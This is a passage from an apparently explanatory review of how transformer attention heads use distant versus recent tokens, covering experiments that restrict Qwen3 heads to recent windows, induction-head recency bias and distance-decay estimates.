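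In Liu's experiment, the secret code appeared only once, far back, but the model found it without help because the question repeated the words directly before the code, and attention heads could match them. A story in progress, by contrast, contains no words that match the instruction "answer only in French". Falling attention is most likely to limit a model when the information it needs lies in a few distant tokens, nothing nearer repeats it, and the current text gives heads little to match.

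### Restricting heads to recent text

Ghaddar and colleagues tested the importance of distant attention by restricting heads of Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens. If a head's measured locality shows whether it needs distant text, restricting the most local heads should do little harm.

They compared several ways of choosing which heads to restrict. The simplest used the share of each head's attention that falls inside the window. Another used repeated random tokens to find the heads that attend to earlier copies, then restricted the other heads first. A third scaled each attention weight by its estimated effect on the model's loss. They also searched for good combinations of heads by trial and error. The table gives Qwen3-14B's average scores on retrieving facts from texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The unrestricted model scored 99.6.

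| How the heads were chosen | 25% of heads restricted | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention inside the window | 96.9 | 87.0 | 30.2 |
| Attention to earlier copies | 98.9 | 88.0 | 71.3 |
| Attention weighted by effect on loss | 98.8 | 93.7 | 71.6 |
| Search | 99.2 | 94.0 | 83.6 |

In this model, locality is a fair guide for choosing the first quarter of the heads to restrict and a poor one after that. It failed earlier in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. With half the heads restricted, the score fell from 92.7 to 12.3 when heads were chosen by attention share alone, and to 76.4 when they were chosen by both attention share and effect on the loss.

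An average hides rare but important long-range attention. A head might attend to nearby tokens for 99 queries in 100, and to a token 10,000 positions back for the one that depends on a fact stated there. Attention sinks also complicate the test. A head that puts much of its attention on the first token looks less local, and some of the damage may come from preventing later queries from attending to that token.

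The choice of heads also depended on how many were to be restricted. The search dropped 26% to 30% of the heads it chose at 25% when it chose again at 50%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. When the researchers put these heads back into the 50% set in place of randomly selected ones, scores fell by 6 to 21 points. This is weaker evidence than it appears for their view that heads change roles once others are restricted. Random changes to a well-chosen set would probably lower the score too, and the researchers did not test swaps with other heads.

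*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) finds much more stability in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. A small group of heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved distant tokens well, and each head's retrieval score stayed nearly the same across documents. This is consistent with the turnover that Ghaddar and colleagues found, because a head can behave the same way from text to text in an intact model and still become more important when other heads can no longer attend to distant tokens.

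Further training can reverse some of the loss. After training on another 2.5 billion tokens with three quarters of their heads restricted, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models nearly regained their original retrieval scores, as long as the initial choice of heads was good. The unrestricted quarter can evidently carry most of the distant information these tests require. The models recovered less fully on a broader set of long-text tasks.

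Removing all distant attention does more damage than thinning it out. *ATFlash* (2026) compares two ways to save computation in models with rotary encoding. One keeps only the most recent 44% of the context, while the other sets a separate window for each rotary wavelength and still covers every distance. For the same amount of computation, the recent-token window changed the models' predictions over a hundred times as much as the separate windows did, measured by KL divergence.

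### Recency in an induction head

Induction heads show how content and distance combine. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* studies a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. In each 13-token test sequence, token A was followed first by B and later by C, then appeared again at the end, so both B and C were reasonable predictions. When the second A was far from the end, the model gave B and C similar probabilities. When it was within four tokens of the end, C was clearly more likely, and the induction head also gave C more attention.

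The head attended more to recent tokens even when nothing matched. In a sequence of 48 random tokens, its attention rose towards the end. This trend remained with the position embeddings and all but one of the first-layer heads removed, so it doesn't depend on the learned position vectors.

The post suggests that averaging causes the preference for recent tokens. Most first-layer heads in this model spread their attention widely, so with random tokens their output at position $n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The output is about five times as long at position 2 as at position 50, and this difference gives later heads information about position. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the post does not show how a shorter output raises a token's attention score. If it is right, rescaling the first layer's outputs to equal length should remove the preference.

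A weak preference for nearby tokens matters mainly when matches compete. The small models that Mistry and colleagues trained have an estimated decay length of about 345 tokens. At that decay length, a match 100 tokens closer than an equally good one gets 1.3 times as much weight. But a match strong enough to multiply a token's weight by 20 offsets about 1,030 tokens of extra distance, slightly more than GPT-2's whole context.

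Larger models show a similar balance between using distant words and giving recent ones a slight advantage. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that came after it in the list, about 250 tokens earlier. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models also gave slightly higher probability to words near the end of the list.

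Removing induction heads lowered the probability of the word after the earlier copy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing 100 other heads usually raised the probability in the models tested. Both kinds of removal tended to strengthen the preference for the end of the list, so induction heads can't be the only source of that preference.

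Matching also stays strong over distance in ordinary prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* compares the attention that heads in a 7-billion-parameter model give to earlier copies of a word with each head's average attention at the same distance. Copies received more attention than average, and their advantage was almost the same when the comparison included only tokens at least 65 places back. Heads also gave more weight to copies that continued a longer repeated phrase.
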